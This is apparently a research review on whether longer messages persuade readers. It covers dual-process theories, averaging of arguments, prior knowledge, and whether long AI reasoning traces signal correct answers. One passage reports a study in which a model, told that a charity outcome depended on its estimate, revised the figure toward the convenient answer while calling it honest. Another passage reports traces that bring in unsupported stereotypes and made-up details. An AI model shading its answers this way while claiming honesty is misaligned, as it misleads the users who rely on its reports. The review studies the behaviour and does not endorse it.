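Chaiken's findings mostly agree with Petty and Cacioppo's. Her uninvolved students, like theirs, changed their opinions more when they were given more arguments. Her involved students behaved much as Petty and Cacioppo's did when the arguments were strong. The studies can seem to conflict because a quick reading suggests that the number of arguments matters to involved people in Chaiken's study and to uninvolved people in Petty and Cacioppo's.

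The remaining difference could have several causes. Nine arguments may look like a lot when six do not. Chaiken's uninvolved students also had another cue, since the administrator had just praised or insulted people like them. The experiments also created involvement differently, as Petty and Cacioppo told students that a policy would affect them, whereas Chaiken led hers to expect a discussion. Someone who expects a discussion may want an opinion they can defend, and extra arguments help with that whether or not the policy matters to them.

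*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) found neither pattern. It compared nine arguments with three, and raised involvement by letting students vote on their own final examination questions. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality. Students given this vote did report more involvement, but the number of arguments had no significant effect on any outcome, alone or in combination with involvement.

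According to the study, mentioning a final exam may have made all the students more diligent, including those who were supposed to be uninvolved. That fits the theory, because diligent readers might not find nine middling arguments much more persuasive than three. But this explanation came after the results. A modest effect of number could also have gone undetected, as the interaction may have in 1985. The experiment therefore casts some doubt on how dependable the effect of number is, but doesn't show that there is no effect.

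The Rotman School of Management describes a study, probably Calder, Insko and Yandell's, published in 1974, in which people imagined being jurors. They read one, four or seven arguments from the prosecution and one, four or seven from the defence. The more arguments the prosecution had, the guiltier they judged the defendant, and extra defence arguments had the opposite effect. A careful juror should respond this way if each argument adds evidence, so the result can't show that anyone was using the length rule.

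Combining studies does not automatically solve this problem. Stiff's *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues* used meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) to examine how supporting information affects attitudes. Stiff proposed that involvement and knowledge change the influence of arguments and cues, and found support for two of the resulting predictions. But supporting information is evidence for the conclusion, so even a precise estimate of its effect would not show whether extra words that support nothing persuade people.

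### When extra reasons weaken a message

An extra reason in favour can make a message less persuasive, which would not happen if readers simply added up the reasons they were given. Weaver and colleagues tested this with public-information campaigns that listed ten reasons to do something. In one study, 34 smokers saw either a complete list from the US National Institutes of Health or only its two strongest reasons. The complete list included reducing the risk of a heart attack and having better-smelling clothes. Smokers who saw two reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.90 for those who saw all ten.

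In a similar study, 107 students rated their likelihood of voting at 6.25 after three strong reasons and 5.54 after ten reasons that included the same three. Both differences were significant, but the samples were small, especially the sample of smokers, so the true effects may well be smaller.

People who write such lists apparently expect the opposite. When Weaver and colleagues asked 34 other people to choose the campaign that would persuade the most smokers, 88% chose the one with ten reasons.

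Weaver and colleagues explain the result by averaging. Readers form an impression of how good the reasons are overall, and better-smelling clothes bring the average down. A simple version of this idea also accounts for several of the earlier results. Suppose a reader's starting opinion counts as one more item in the average:

opinion after reading = (starting opinion + sum of argument values) ÷ (number of arguments + 1)

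If a reader starts at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 and each strong argument has a value of 8, three strong arguments bring the reader to 6.5 and nine bring them to 7.4, because the starting opinion counts for less as arguments are added. If weak arguments have a value of 0, three leave the reader at 0.5 and nine at 0.2. Adding arguments therefore helps when they are strong and hurts when they are weak, as it did among Petty and Cacioppo's involved students. With middling arguments, valued at 4, the reader ends up at 3.5 after three and 3.8 after nine, a difference that an experiment like the one from 1987 could easily miss.

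Under this formula, an extra argument helps only if its value is above the reader's current opinion. Obermaier and Koch (2024) reported results consistent with this in *The paradox of argument strength*. Across four experiments, moderately strong arguments added to the effect of a strong one, while weak arguments reduced it. In an experiment on a proposed railway line, the strong argument was that the journey would be half an hour shorter, and the weak ones included a quieter ride. Average support on a five-point scale was 3.75 with the strong argument alone, 3.47 when three weak ones accompanied it, and 2.70 with the weak ones alone.

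Their experiment on renovating a cultural centre had the opposite result. The average was 3.88 with only a strong argument about energy use and 4.22 with three supposedly weak arguments about windows, lighting and terrace tiles added. Obermaier and Koch suggest that these arguments weren't weak enough. Readers had rated them only 0.78 points below the strong one on a five-point scale, compared with 1.31 points for the railway.

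The size of the gap can't be the whole explanation, though. In Weaver and colleagues' smoking study, the two strongest reasons scored 6.61 for seriousness and the other eight averaged 5.79. That gap of 0.82 on a seven-point scale is proportionally smaller than the gap for the cultural centre, yet the extra reasons reduced persuasion. Under the formula, the number of strong arguments at the start might explain the difference. Obermaier and Koch started with one, and Weaver and colleagues started with two. One argument worth 8 brings the reader to 5, so further arguments worth 5.5 would help. Two arguments worth 8 bring the reader to 6, so the same further arguments would hurt. But these values are invented and can be adjusted to fit many different results, so the example shows only that the two findings needn't contradict each other.

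Averaging requires readers to pay some attention to how strong each reason is, and less attentive readers might not. Weaver and colleagues tested this in a third study, with 54 students who wanted to be fit. Among those who enjoyed effortful thinking, the average intention to exercise was 4.99 after three strong reasons and 3.66 after ten mixed ones. Among those who enjoyed it less, the average was slightly higher after the longer list (4.62, compared with 4.21 after the shorter one), but the difference was not significant. The interaction was right at the threshold of significance (p = .05).

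We would expect this pattern if less thoughtful readers used the length rule, but it could also arise if they used no rule and ignored most of the list. The longer list also had weaker reasons on average, so the experiment could not separate the persuasive effect of length from the opposite effect of diluting strong reasons with weaker ones. Dilution could hide a real length effect in any study that lengthens a message by adding weaker reasons.

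### A clean test of the length rule

To test the rule directly, an experimenter would write the same content at different word counts, as in the wordy version of the library message. Before the experiment, a separate group of readers should each read one version and list every reason and fact they can find in it. The lists should match across versions. These readers should also rate the strength and clarity of the arguments, and there should be enough of them to rule out more than a trivial difference between versions. Ratings of overall strength are not enough on their own, because two messages can seem equally strong while containing different facts.

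Padding a message without changing anything else is difficult. Wordy prose can irritate people, and if it irritates knowledgeable readers more, they will seem unaffected by length when they actually dislike the style. Longer texts also take more time to read and often repeat claims, which might make those claims feel familiar and therefore true. One remedy would be to give everyone the same page and tell half of them that it is the full text and the other half that it summarises a forty-page report. This would change the apparent length without changing what people read. But a forty-page report may well contain more evidence than its summary, so the effect of length would still be mixed with the effect of information.

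The best design would therefore use both methods, with strong and weak arguments on several topics and readers who differ in knowledge. Asking readers how well supported the conclusion seemed would help show whether they inferred strength from length.

Such an experiment would need far more people than the early ones had. If the difference between low- and high-knowledge readers were as large as Wood and colleagues estimated, a design like theirs would need roughly 330 students to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true difference were half as large, the design would need about 1,300.

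## The rule that length implies strength, and when it is right

Even if a clean experiment found that length persuades, it would not show why. The usual explanation is that readers apply a rule, learned from experience, that length implies strength. There are rival explanations, and some psychologists doubt that applying such a rule is a different process from weighing an argument. Whether the rule misleads readers depends on which messages they are reading.

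### From experience to judgment

Wood and colleagues suppose that people learn the rule from the messages they encounter. If compelling messages tend to have longer and more detailed arguments than weak ones, people may come to associate length with strength. Wood and colleagues give no figures for how strong this association is.

People could also derive the length rule from a belief that those who know a lot about a subject have more to say about it. Chaiken (1980) suggested that the rule "people generally agree with people they like" might similarly rest on a more basic association between liking and similarity, or might come from past dealings with others.

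Chaiken and Ledgerwood treat heuristics as if-then associations stored in memory. To affect a judgment, a rule must be in the reader's memory, come to mind during the judgment, and seem reliable to the reader in that case. For example, someone might treat length as a sign of strength in a scientific report but not in an advertisement.

Suppose a council member with no engineering background receives a 60-page report that recommends replacing a bridge. She sees how long it is before she reads it. The rule comes to mind, perhaps without her noticing, and she knows of no reason to doubt it for engineering reports. She infers that the recommendation probably has good support and leans toward accepting it. If that makes her confident enough, she can decide without reading further. Otherwise she will turn to the load calculations, and may find that she can't follow them.

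What people want to believe can affect which rules they use. Chaiken and Ledgerwood give the example of a person who trusts experts when an expert supports her cherished values, but switches to the rule that "outsiders can't be trusted" when the expert threatens them. Similarly, a council member who wants a new bridge might see the length of a report recommending it as a sign of care, while an opponent might see it as padding.

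### Reminding readers of the rule

If readers use a stored rule that length implies strength, reminding them of it should make length matter more. Earlier research showed this effect among people who were uninvolved in the topic, according to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. The summary doesn't identify the research, but it may be 1992 work by Chaiken and others, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood cite for the claim that people use a heuristic only if it is accessible and seems reliable.

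Without a design or any numbers, this is weak support for the rule. Even a large effect would be ambiguous, because readers who have just heard that long messages tend to be strong may use the rule only because the experimenter mentioned it. The evidence would be more convincing if a reminder worked on people who already believed the rule but not on people who doubted it.

The project itself set out to show that reminders help arguments too. For example, an advertisement could first mention living a long, healthy life, so that viewers have this value in mind when they hear the case against smoking. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, describe a similar finding by Howard that uninvolved or distracted people found "don't put all your eggs in one basket" more persuasive than its less familiar equivalent, "don't risk everything on a single venture". Ease of recall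 therefore seems to matter for arguments too, so an effect of reminders would not show that the length rule works differently from an argument.

### Seeming expert and feeling informed

Length could change opinions even if nobody believed that long messages have better support. A reader might instead think that anyone who can write so much must know the subject, and then apply the rule that experts are usually right.

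*Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) supports part of this explanation. It reports that giving many arguments makes people seem more expert but also more intent on persuading. These impressions could have opposite effects, since an obvious attempt to persuade may make readers wary. An experiment might therefore find no effect of length because the two effects cancel out.

Bohner, Moskowitz and Chaiken (1995), in *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion*, propose that people sometimes process systematically first to work out how expert a source is. That might explain why expertise ratings in the 1985 experiment rose most with length among the knowledgeable students. But length didn't affect those students' opinions, so perceived expertise is a poor explanation of the experiment's main result.

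An experimenter could separate the two explanations by stating the author's credentials at the start. If length persuades readers because they take it as a sign of expertise, its effect should shrink once they know the credentials. If readers are using the length rule, the credentials should make less difference to that effect.

A longer message may also make readers feel better informed. Tormala and Petty (2007), in *Contextual contrast and perceived knowledge*, changed this feeling without changing the message. They had 44 students at Ohio State University read about a fictitious department store, Smith's. Some read about six of its departments and others about only one. All the students then read the same message, which described three of the eight departments at Brown's, another fictitious store.

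Those who had read less about Smith's felt they knew more about Brown's, averaging 5.62 on a nine-point scale compared with 4.23 for the others. They also liked Brown's more (6.66 compared with 5.47). Once Tormala and Petty controlled for how informed the students felt, the standardised effect of the first message on liking fell from −.46 to −.12 and was no longer significant. They found the same contrast when the first message was about a car or a person.

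The students who had read less about Smith's may have learned more about Brown's. They recalled an average of roughly 6.0 facts about Brown's, while the others recalled roughly 4.1, a difference just short of significance. The statistical control also cannot prove that feeling informed caused the liking, because something else might have caused both.

This account concerns how much readers think they know, whereas the length rule concerns how well supported they think the message is. The results fit either explanation, because the description of Brown's may have looked long after a single paragraph about Smith's, and students may have applied the length rule to that impression. To distinguish the two explanations, a study would need to ask readers both how informed they feel and how well supported the conclusion seems. Under either one, the same message can count as long or short depending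 on what the reader has just read.

### Whether a rule of thumb is a different process

Kruglanski and Thompson argue that cues and arguments are two kinds of evidence and that people reason from both in the same way. They call this theory the unimodel, and compare the difference between cues and arguments to the difference between caplets and tablets of the same painkiller. The argument runs as follows:

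1. Information persuades people when they hold a belief that connects it to the conclusion. Suppose an environmental specialist says that freon destroys the ozone layer and calls for a ban. This is a good argument to someone who believes that governments should ban whatever thins the ozone layer.
2. Cues persuade in the same way. Someone without that belief may think that experts are usually right, and can reason from the specialist's expertise to the same conclusion.
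3. Drawing a conclusion from evidence takes motivation and ability, and long or complicated evidence takes more of both.
4. A cue can be long and complicated, and an argument can be short and simple.
5. In earlier experiments, however, the cues were short and usually came first, while the arguments were longer and came later.
6. Involvement may therefore have made arguments more influential because they were harder to process, and not because they were arguments.

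The fifth premise is about what experimenters did, so Kruglanski and Thompson checked 13 prominent studies. They judged the cue easier to process in every one. Their table lists the cue as coming first in ten studies (nine in their text) and at the same time as the arguments in the others. In two studies, the cue and the arguments were about equally long. One was Chaiken's first experiment, where the administrator's likability still affected only uninvolved students. A shorter cue can't explain that result, although the cue came first and may have been easier to take in.

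Researchers tested the theory by lengthening a cue, the information about the source's expertise. Students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé for David Whittaker, then his letter in favour of a comprehensive exam for seniors. The résumé presented him as an expert on either university curricula or physical education for children. On a scale from −4 to 4, involved students rated the exam 0.22 when he was presented as a curriculum expert and −0.95 when he was presented as a physical education expert. His expertise made no reliable difference among uninvolved students. In the Missouri experiment of 1981, which identified the source in a short statement, expertise had mattered mostly to uninvolved students.

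In a later experiment, all the students were involved, and half had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. Some read the full résumé, and others read a two-sentence summary of about 50 words. The table shows how much more, in points, the students favoured the exam when Whittaker was a curriculum expert.

| Whittaker's background | Undistracted students | Distracted students |
|---|---|---|
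| Two sentences | 1.09 | 1.86 |
| One page | 1.86 | −1.08 |

Distraction removed the advantage of expertise only when students had to find that expertise in a full-page résumé, as the unimodel predicts, and the three-way interaction was significant (F = 6.10, p < .02). But distraction should have reduced the advantage to zero, and instead the distracted students who read the full résumé agreed more with the physical education specialist than with the expert. An earlier experiment with the same résumé found a smaller reversal of 0.74 points. The theory therefore doesn't explain part of the interaction.

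Their last experiment used no cue. They gave 174 students two one-sentence arguments and then six longer ones, and varied the strength of each set separately. Among uninvolved students, strengthening the short arguments raised support by 1.27 points and strengthening the long ones raised it by 0.08. Among involved students, the increases were 0.20 for the short arguments and 1.61 for the long ones. The strength of the short arguments therefore mattered mainly to uninvolved students, as cues had in earlier experiments.

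Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues (2005) reached the same conclusion in a later paper, *Informational length and order of presentation as determinants of persuasion*. They found that the relative brevity of the information and its position in the sequence explained the differences in persuasion, but whether it was a cue or an argument did not.

Dual-process theorists could reply in several ways. Petty and Cacioppo had already written that cues need not be simple, and that a fact about the source can serve as an argument when people are thinking hard. Both statements are compatible with a long résumé swaying involved readers. The heuristic-systematic model offers a more specific explanation. It predicts that a source will influence what readers think of the content when the arguments are ambiguous, and Whittaker's letter mixed four fairly weak arguments with two strong ones.

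Kruglanski and Thompson anticipated this second reply and looked at the thoughts students had listed. If the résumé had affected how students read the letter, it should have changed their thoughts about the letter's arguments. With the long résumé, the researchers found little sign of this. Changes in opinion were instead associated with thoughts about the exam in general and with new arguments the students came up with themselves. With the two-sentence summary, however, thoughts about the letter's arguments did account for the effect of expertise, as the heuristic-systematic model would predict.

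An experiment by Haugtvedt and Wegener also fits the unimodel awkwardly. They gave people two equally strong messages that took opposite sides. The second message had more influence on uninvolved people, and the first had more influence on involved people. Kruglanski and Thompson suggest that the involved people formed an opinion as they read, and that this counteracted the closer attention they would have paid to the second message.

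These results are good evidence that past experiments confounded the type of information with how hard it was to process. They are weaker evidence that there is only one process, because two processes could respond to distraction and involvement in the same way. Chaiken and Ledgerwood still described two modes of processing in 2012.

The disagreement matters less for length than it may seem. Order can't explain why uninvolved readers respond to length, because a message's length can't come before the message in the way a source's name can. Kruglanski and Thompson themselves list the number of arguments as a cue that arrives together with the arguments. But length is about as easy to process as information can be, so all the theories predict that people who are unwilling or unable to do more will rely on it. To test the theories against each other, an experimenter would have to make length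 hard to judge, for instance by spreading a message across dozens of linked pages. The unimodel predicts that motivated readers would then respond to length more than unmotivated ones.

The theories differ more over knowledge. The elaboration likelihood model implies that knowledge weakens the effect of length, while the heuristic-systematic model allows exceptions. In the unimodel, knowledge consists of beliefs that connect evidence to conclusions. For example, a physician can diagnose a slipped disk from a scan because she knows what the pattern means. Kruglanski and Thompson call this knowledge "capability" and distinguish it from "capacity", the attention a person has to spare.

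A reader with more background knowledge can get more out of the arguments and so relies less on length. But some of that knowledge may be about length. A journal editor who has learned that one-page solutions to famous problems are usually wrong would rely on length more than a novice does. Under the unimodel, knowledge should therefore weaken the length rule only in readers who have better evidence to use or who have learned that the rule is unreliable.

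### What a long message is evidence of

Cue validity is how well a cue predicts quality or correctness in a particular set of messages. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets half of them right, and produces long reasoning traces for 40% of its correct answers and 60% of its incorrect ones.

| | Long trace | Short trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Incorrect | 30 | 20 | 50 |

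Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is correct once we know that its trace is long:

P(correct | long) = P(long | correct) × P(correct) ÷ P(long) = (0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.4

Seeing a long trace should lower a reader's confidence in an answer from 50% to 40%. A reader who has the association backwards, and thinks that 60% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones have long traces, will use the same formula and raise their confidence to 60%. If this reader accepts every answer with a long trace and rejects the rest, 40 of the 100 verdicts will be right, compared with about 50 from tossing a coin.

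How much a long trace lowers the probability that an answer is correct depends on how often the model is right overall. If it is right 90% of the time and the other figures stay the same, an answer with a long trace is still about 86% likely to be correct, and one with a short trace about 93%. Rejecting answers because their traces are long would then also be a mistake, since most of those answers are right.

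A cue can also be useful to one reader of a message and useless to another. Someone who has found the error in a proof learns nothing more from its page count, but someone who can't check the proof might learn a little. If length does predict quality, it may be sensible for novices to use it and for experts to ignore it.

We can't judge from the 1985 experiment whether the rule is a bad one. The long and short messages were about equally strong, so length was almost useless as a sign of strength, but the students had no way of knowing that. They may have been applying a rule that had worked well for them elsewhere.

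Careful people sometimes pay more attention to the amount of evidence than careless people do. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment by Darke and colleagues in which students learned that 80% of the people in a poll supported or opposed comprehensive exams. The poll covered either 10 students or 1,000. Uninvolved students followed the majority regardless of the poll's size, while involved students found the larger poll more persuasive. The involved students were right, because the standard error of an 80% result is about 13 percentage points with 10 people and 1.3 with 1,000.

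Whether longer human writing has better support depends partly on whether "better" means more support in total or stronger reasons on average. Extra length can come from good evidence or from padding. The ten-reason lists that Weaver and colleagues tested contained more support in total than the short lists, but their reasons were weaker on average. A smoker would be right to think that the longer list contains more of the case for quitting, but wrong to take its length as a sign that each reason is strong.

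The rule's validity is hard to measure from readers' ratings. If teachers give longer essays higher marks, the longer essays may be better, or the teachers may be using the rule themselves. A fairer test needs a standard of quality that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the text, such as whether a forecast came true. Validity can also change over time. Once writers realise that readers trust length, those with weak arguments have a reason to write more, and length becomes a worse guide.

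### Long reasoning traces and correct answers

AI models make this easier to study, because researchers can collect thousands of traces for questions with known answers. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) does this with questions that invite stereotypes. In the ambiguous ones, the text didn't contain the answer, so the correct response was "Unknown". In one example about age and technology, the trace first reached "Unknown", then added assumptions about older people and ended with a biased answer.

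Most of the analysis of length used R1-Llama-8B, a small model trained to write out its reasoning. In every demographic category, its incorrect answers tended to follow longer reasoning traces. On BBQ, the main benchmark, the correlation between length and correctness was −0.16 for ambiguous questions and −0.23 for unambiguous ones. On two other benchmarks, it was −0.15 and −0.17. All four correlations were statistically significant, but even the strongest accounts for only about 5% of the variation in correctness.

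This model's correlation of −0.16 is close to the −0.2 in the invented example above, but the model was right much more often, answering 79% of the ambiguous BBQ questions correctly. If we divided its traces into a longer and a shorter half, that correlation would mean that roughly 72% of answers were correct after the longer traces and 85% after the shorter ones. Contrary to the length rule, answers are less likely to be right after longer traces, though most of them still are.

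To see what made the traces long, Luo and colleagues also counted words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders. On ambiguous questions, traces with up to two of these words did about as well as traces with none, but accuracy fell sharply with three or more. Three annotators then examined 300 examples of faulty reasoning and found that 85% repeated a stereotype that the text didn't support, and 74% brought in irrelevant or made-up information. The extra length in these traces often came from the model adding unsupported reasons for an answer.

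Removing reasoning can make answers worse. When Luo and colleagues made two models skip the trace and answer immediately, average accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points and the answers became more biased. They also compared three models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions of similar models that they asked to reason step by step. Each table cell gives the ordinary model's percentage first and the reasoning model's second. A bias score of zero means the model's answers lean neither toward the stereotype nor against it.

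| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, unambiguous | Bias, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 92.9, 84.3 | 3.4, 6.6 | 83.6, 86.2 | 10.8, 5.9 |
| Llama 8B | 80.0, 78.9 | 7.1, 7.9 | 87.7, 90.5 | 5.4, 7.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.7, 91.7 | 1.0, 5.2 | 89.7, 95.4 | 3.7, 1.2 |

The reasoning models did better where the text contained the answer, and two of the three were also less biased there. They did worse where the correct answer was "Unknown", perhaps because longer reasoning makes a model more likely to settle on an answer. Luo and colleagues point out that the models in each pair also differ in other parts of their training, so reasoning may not have caused these results. They cite earlier work in which longer reasoning improved performance in mathematics and coding, and other work in which it worsened performance in mathematics. The validity of length as a cue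 evidently varies by task.

A trace may also be long because the model was searching for an answer it preferred. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. In one case, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. According to the summary of its trace, Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million and revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimate as honest. Someone applying the length rule would probably take the four revisions as a sign of care, but here they led to the convenient answer. Betley and colleagues did not test whether longer traces are more biased in general.

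Question difficulty complicates all comparisons of long and short traces. Models tend to write more on hard questions and also get them wrong more often. Longer traces could therefore be wrong more often even if additional reasoning always helped. The invented figures below show how.

| Questions | Correct after a long trace | Correct after a short trace |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
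| Hard | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Among both easy and hard questions, answers with long traces are right 10 percentage points more often than those with short traces. Across all questions, they are right 20 points less often, because most long traces belong to hard questions. Luo and colleagues reported correlations for each demographic category, but a category can contain both easy and hard questions, so difficulty might explain some or all of the relationship they found.

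Researchers can remove the effect of difficulty by having a model answer the same question many times and comparing its longer attempts with its shorter ones. Whether they should depends on what the reader has to judge. If the reader sees one answer to each of many questions, a long trace may be a useful sign that the question was hard, so the relevant comparison is across all questions. If an annotator compares two answers to the same question, difficulty is already constant. In the invented example, the annotator would do better to prefer the longer trace, but the reader who sees one answer per question should be more suspicious of long traces.

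## What prior knowledge is, and whether it reduces reliance on length

Readers seldom know how well length predicts quality in the messages they read. Those who know the subject can check the arguments instead, and the 1985 claim is that they therefore pay little attention to length. To test this, a researcher must identify which readers know the subject. The usual measures can give different results for the same person, and some partly measure something other than knowledge.

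### Four measures of knowledge

Wood limited the time people had to write the lists used for the retrieval score, to capture what comes to mind easily rather than everything a person knows. This suits the theory, because a fact that readers can't recall while reading won't help them check an argument. The term "working knowledge" in the title of Biek, Wood and Chaiken (1996), *Working Knowledge, Cognitive Processing, and Attitudes*, expresses a similar idea. But the score counts false beliefs as well as true ones, so someone who lists six myths about recycling scores higher than someone who lists three facts.

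A knowledge test counts only correct answers, but its questions may cover things that aren't in the message. A student might be able to name twenty endangered species without knowing whether environmental regulation slows economic growth.

Self-rated knowledge is how well informed people say they are. It can change even when the information they receive does not, as in Tormala and Petty's department-store experiment. It may still affect how people read. Tormala and Petty cite research in which people who felt more strongly that they knew something searched their memory for longer before giving up. Questions about topic familiarity in studies of AI explanations measure this feeling, at least in part.

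Professional expertise usually means training or a job in the field. Beyond facts, it includes skills such as knowing how certain kinds of studies tend to go wrong. But a job title is a crude measure of it, since people with the same title can know very different things.

In Wood's 1982 data, some of these measures were only loosely related. Students who listed many environmental actions rated their knowledge at 10.11 on a 15-point scale, compared with 8.25 for students who listed few. Of the 25 students who belonged to groups such as the Sierra Club, 19 listed many actions, compared with 70 of the 132 other students. But the number of beliefs students listed was not significantly related to self-rated knowledge or group membership, although beliefs seem closer to knowledge than actions do. The number of beliefs also had a correlation of only .30 with the number of actions.

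The table below describes four invented residents of a town voting on whether to add fluoride to its water. Each reads a long argument in favour that relies on a dental study.

| Reader | Retrieval score | Test score | Self-rating | Ability to check the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | High | High | High | Good |
| Campaigner against fluoride | High | Middling | High | Good at finding faults |
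| Statistician | Low | Low | Low | Good on the numbers only |
| Keen reader of health news | Middling | Low | High | Poor |

The campaigner gets the same retrieval score as the dentist, even though everything she lists may be on one side. She will probably resist the message, but we can't tell from that whether she has judged it well. The same beliefs might lead her to approve of a bad argument against fluoride. To distinguish her from the dentist, an experimenter would need messages on both sides and a count of how many of each reader's beliefs support each side. One-sidedness may have affected Wood's results too, since students who listed many actions were already more in favour of preservation than students who listed few (14.15 compared with 13.22 on a 15-point scale).

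The statistician, by contrast, scores as a novice but may notice that the study had too few patients to support its conclusion. He might still miss that it measured the wrong kind of tooth damage. Whether he counts as knowledgeable therefore depends on which argument he is reading, which a single score for the whole topic can't represent. He could reasonably check one part of the message and judge the rest by its length.

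### Involvement, attitudes and general ability

*Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) defines involvement as a motivational state that arises when an attitude is linked to a person's self-concept. It distinguishes three kinds, in which the attitude is linked to the person's enduring values, their ability to get desirable outcomes, or the impression they make on others. Involvement is different from prior knowledge. Someone waiting for a diagnosis is very involved in a medical question but may know almost nothing about it, while a retired tax accountant may know the tax code well and no longer care about it.

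The students in the Missouri experiment were involved because of outcomes, whereas committed environmentalists are more likely to be involved because of their values. If the two kinds of involvement have different effects, we can't use the Missouri results to estimate how much of the pattern in the 1985 experiment was due to involvement.

A prior attitude is also different from knowledge. Most people favour brushing their teeth, but few have ever had to defend the practice, so they hold a firm attitude with little knowledge to support it. Someone who knows a great deal about phones may have no opinion of a brand that came out this morning. A reader who already has an attitude can rely on it instead of examining the arguments or considering the length of the message.

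Attitudes also affect how people use what they know. Edwards and Smith (1996) argue that people try to undermine evidence against their beliefs. *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes* (1995) suggests that this depends more on commitment than on knowledge. People who were more committed to their position judged evidence more selectively and became more extreme. People whose attitudes were more closely connected to their self-concept, values and knowledge tended to think less selectively about the evidence and look for more information, though their memory was more selective. So knowledgeable people aren't necessarily the most biased, but the two groups will overlap on any topic where the people who know most are also the most committed.

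Wood tried to rule out general ability, which includes intelligence, reading skill and fluency in writing, through a comparison with lists about unrelated topics, with mixed results. Readers need to know something about farming to judge whether the United States will have to plough up its preserved land. But the weak message in the 1985 experiment consisted largely of arguments that readers could see were poor without knowing any ecology, such as that other people should oppose preservation because industrialists would lose profits. If readers with high retrieval scores responded more to the message's weakness, this is therefore limited evidence that their knowledge of the environment helped them to see it.

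### What knowledge could do to the effect of length

The usual explanation is that knowledge lets people scrutinise arguments, so they have less need of a cue. A simple calculation shows how far this should go. Suppose a reader has two estimates of how strong a message is, one from its length and one from reading it. If the estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate way of combining them gives length this share of the total weight:

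weight on length = (reading error)² ÷ ((reading error)² + (length error)²)

Here, each error is the standard deviation of the estimate around the true strength. If a novice's reading error is twice as large as the error from going by length, length should get 80% of the weight. If an expert's reading error is half as large as the error from going by length, length should get 20%. The weight on length falls to zero only when the reader makes no errors. Sensible readers who scrutinise a message should therefore rely on length less as they learn more, but most should still rely on it a little.

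Real readers may not combine the estimates this way. They might ignore length once they feel confident enough, as the heuristic-systematic model allows, or keep giving it as much weight as they did as novices.

Knowledge could also make people harder to persuade in general by supplying them with counterarguments. Wood found evidence of this in 1982, when 65 students read four arguments against preservation. The table shows their opinions afterwards, adjusted for their initial ones. Higher numbers mean they moved further toward the message.

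| | Few actions listed | Many actions listed |
|---|---|---|
| Few beliefs listed | 5.68 | 3.92 |
| Many beliefs listed | 4.33 | 3.26 |

Both differences were significant (F = 7.91 for actions and F = 4.43 for beliefs). Students who listed many actions also produced more counterarguments than those who listed few (2.62 compared with 1.43 on average) and fewer favourable thoughts (0.81 compared with 1.54). When Wood controlled for counterarguments, the effect of actions weakened but remained significant, so counterarguing seems to explain only part of the resistance. The number of beliefs students listed didn't predict how much they counterargued.

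Every student in this experiment read the same message, so it can't show whether knowledge changes the effect of length or argument quality. But resistance alone could make knowledgeable readers look less sensitive to length. The invented novices in this report's first table changed their opinions by 2 points for length and 1 point for quality. If counterarguments halve the effect of every message, knowledgeable readers would move 1 point for length and 0.5 points for quality. Length would affect them less than it affects novices, but still twice as much as quality does. An experimenter who varied only length might conclude that knowledgeable readers were weighing the arguments more carefully.

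The 1985 data don't fit this explanation very well, because the effect of quality grew with knowledge instead of shrinking. But some of that growth came from the low-retrieval readers' odd preference for the weak message.

Knowledge may also bias scrutiny in favour of what the reader already believes. A long message that agrees with a knowledgeable reader may get extra credit for being thorough, while a long message that disagrees gives the reader more details to dispute. If length adds 1 point in the first case and subtracts 1 point in the second, its average effect is zero, even though it affects both responses. Wood and colleagues used only messages against preservation, and nearly all the students favoured it. Some high-retrieval readers may have given the longer message credit while others found more in it to dispute, which would produce much the same averages as if they had all ignored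 its length.

### Evidence from the credibility of the source

If knowledge makes people less dependent on cues in general, it should also reduce the effect of who is speaking. Wood and Kallgren (1988), in *Communicator Attributes and Persuasion*, examined this for likable and expert communicators, again in relation to how much readers could retrieve from memory. Their study extends the 1985 experiment, but it is only indirect evidence about length, because likability and expertise are different cues and people may have different reasons for trusting them.

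Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, combined 53 data sets with about 4,500 people in total. Each compared people who received a message from a credible source with people who received one from a source that wasn't credible. Coders estimated whether the people in each study were likely to know much about the topic and whether they were likely to have an attitude already. The table shows how much more persuasive the credible source was, in standard deviations.

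| | Low or moderate knowledge | High knowledge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The difference of 0.29 was significant, but the difference of 0.09 was not. Kumkale and colleagues conclude that knowledge reduces reliance on the source only when people are forming an attitude for the first time. They argue that people who already have an attitude rely on it, so how much they know matters less.

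This conclusion repeats the mistake of inferring a difference because one result is significant and the other is not. The published statistics imply that the gap between the two differences is about 0.20, with a standard error of roughly 0.16, which puts it only about 1.3 standard errors from zero. Knowledge may well have the same effect whether or not people have an attitude.

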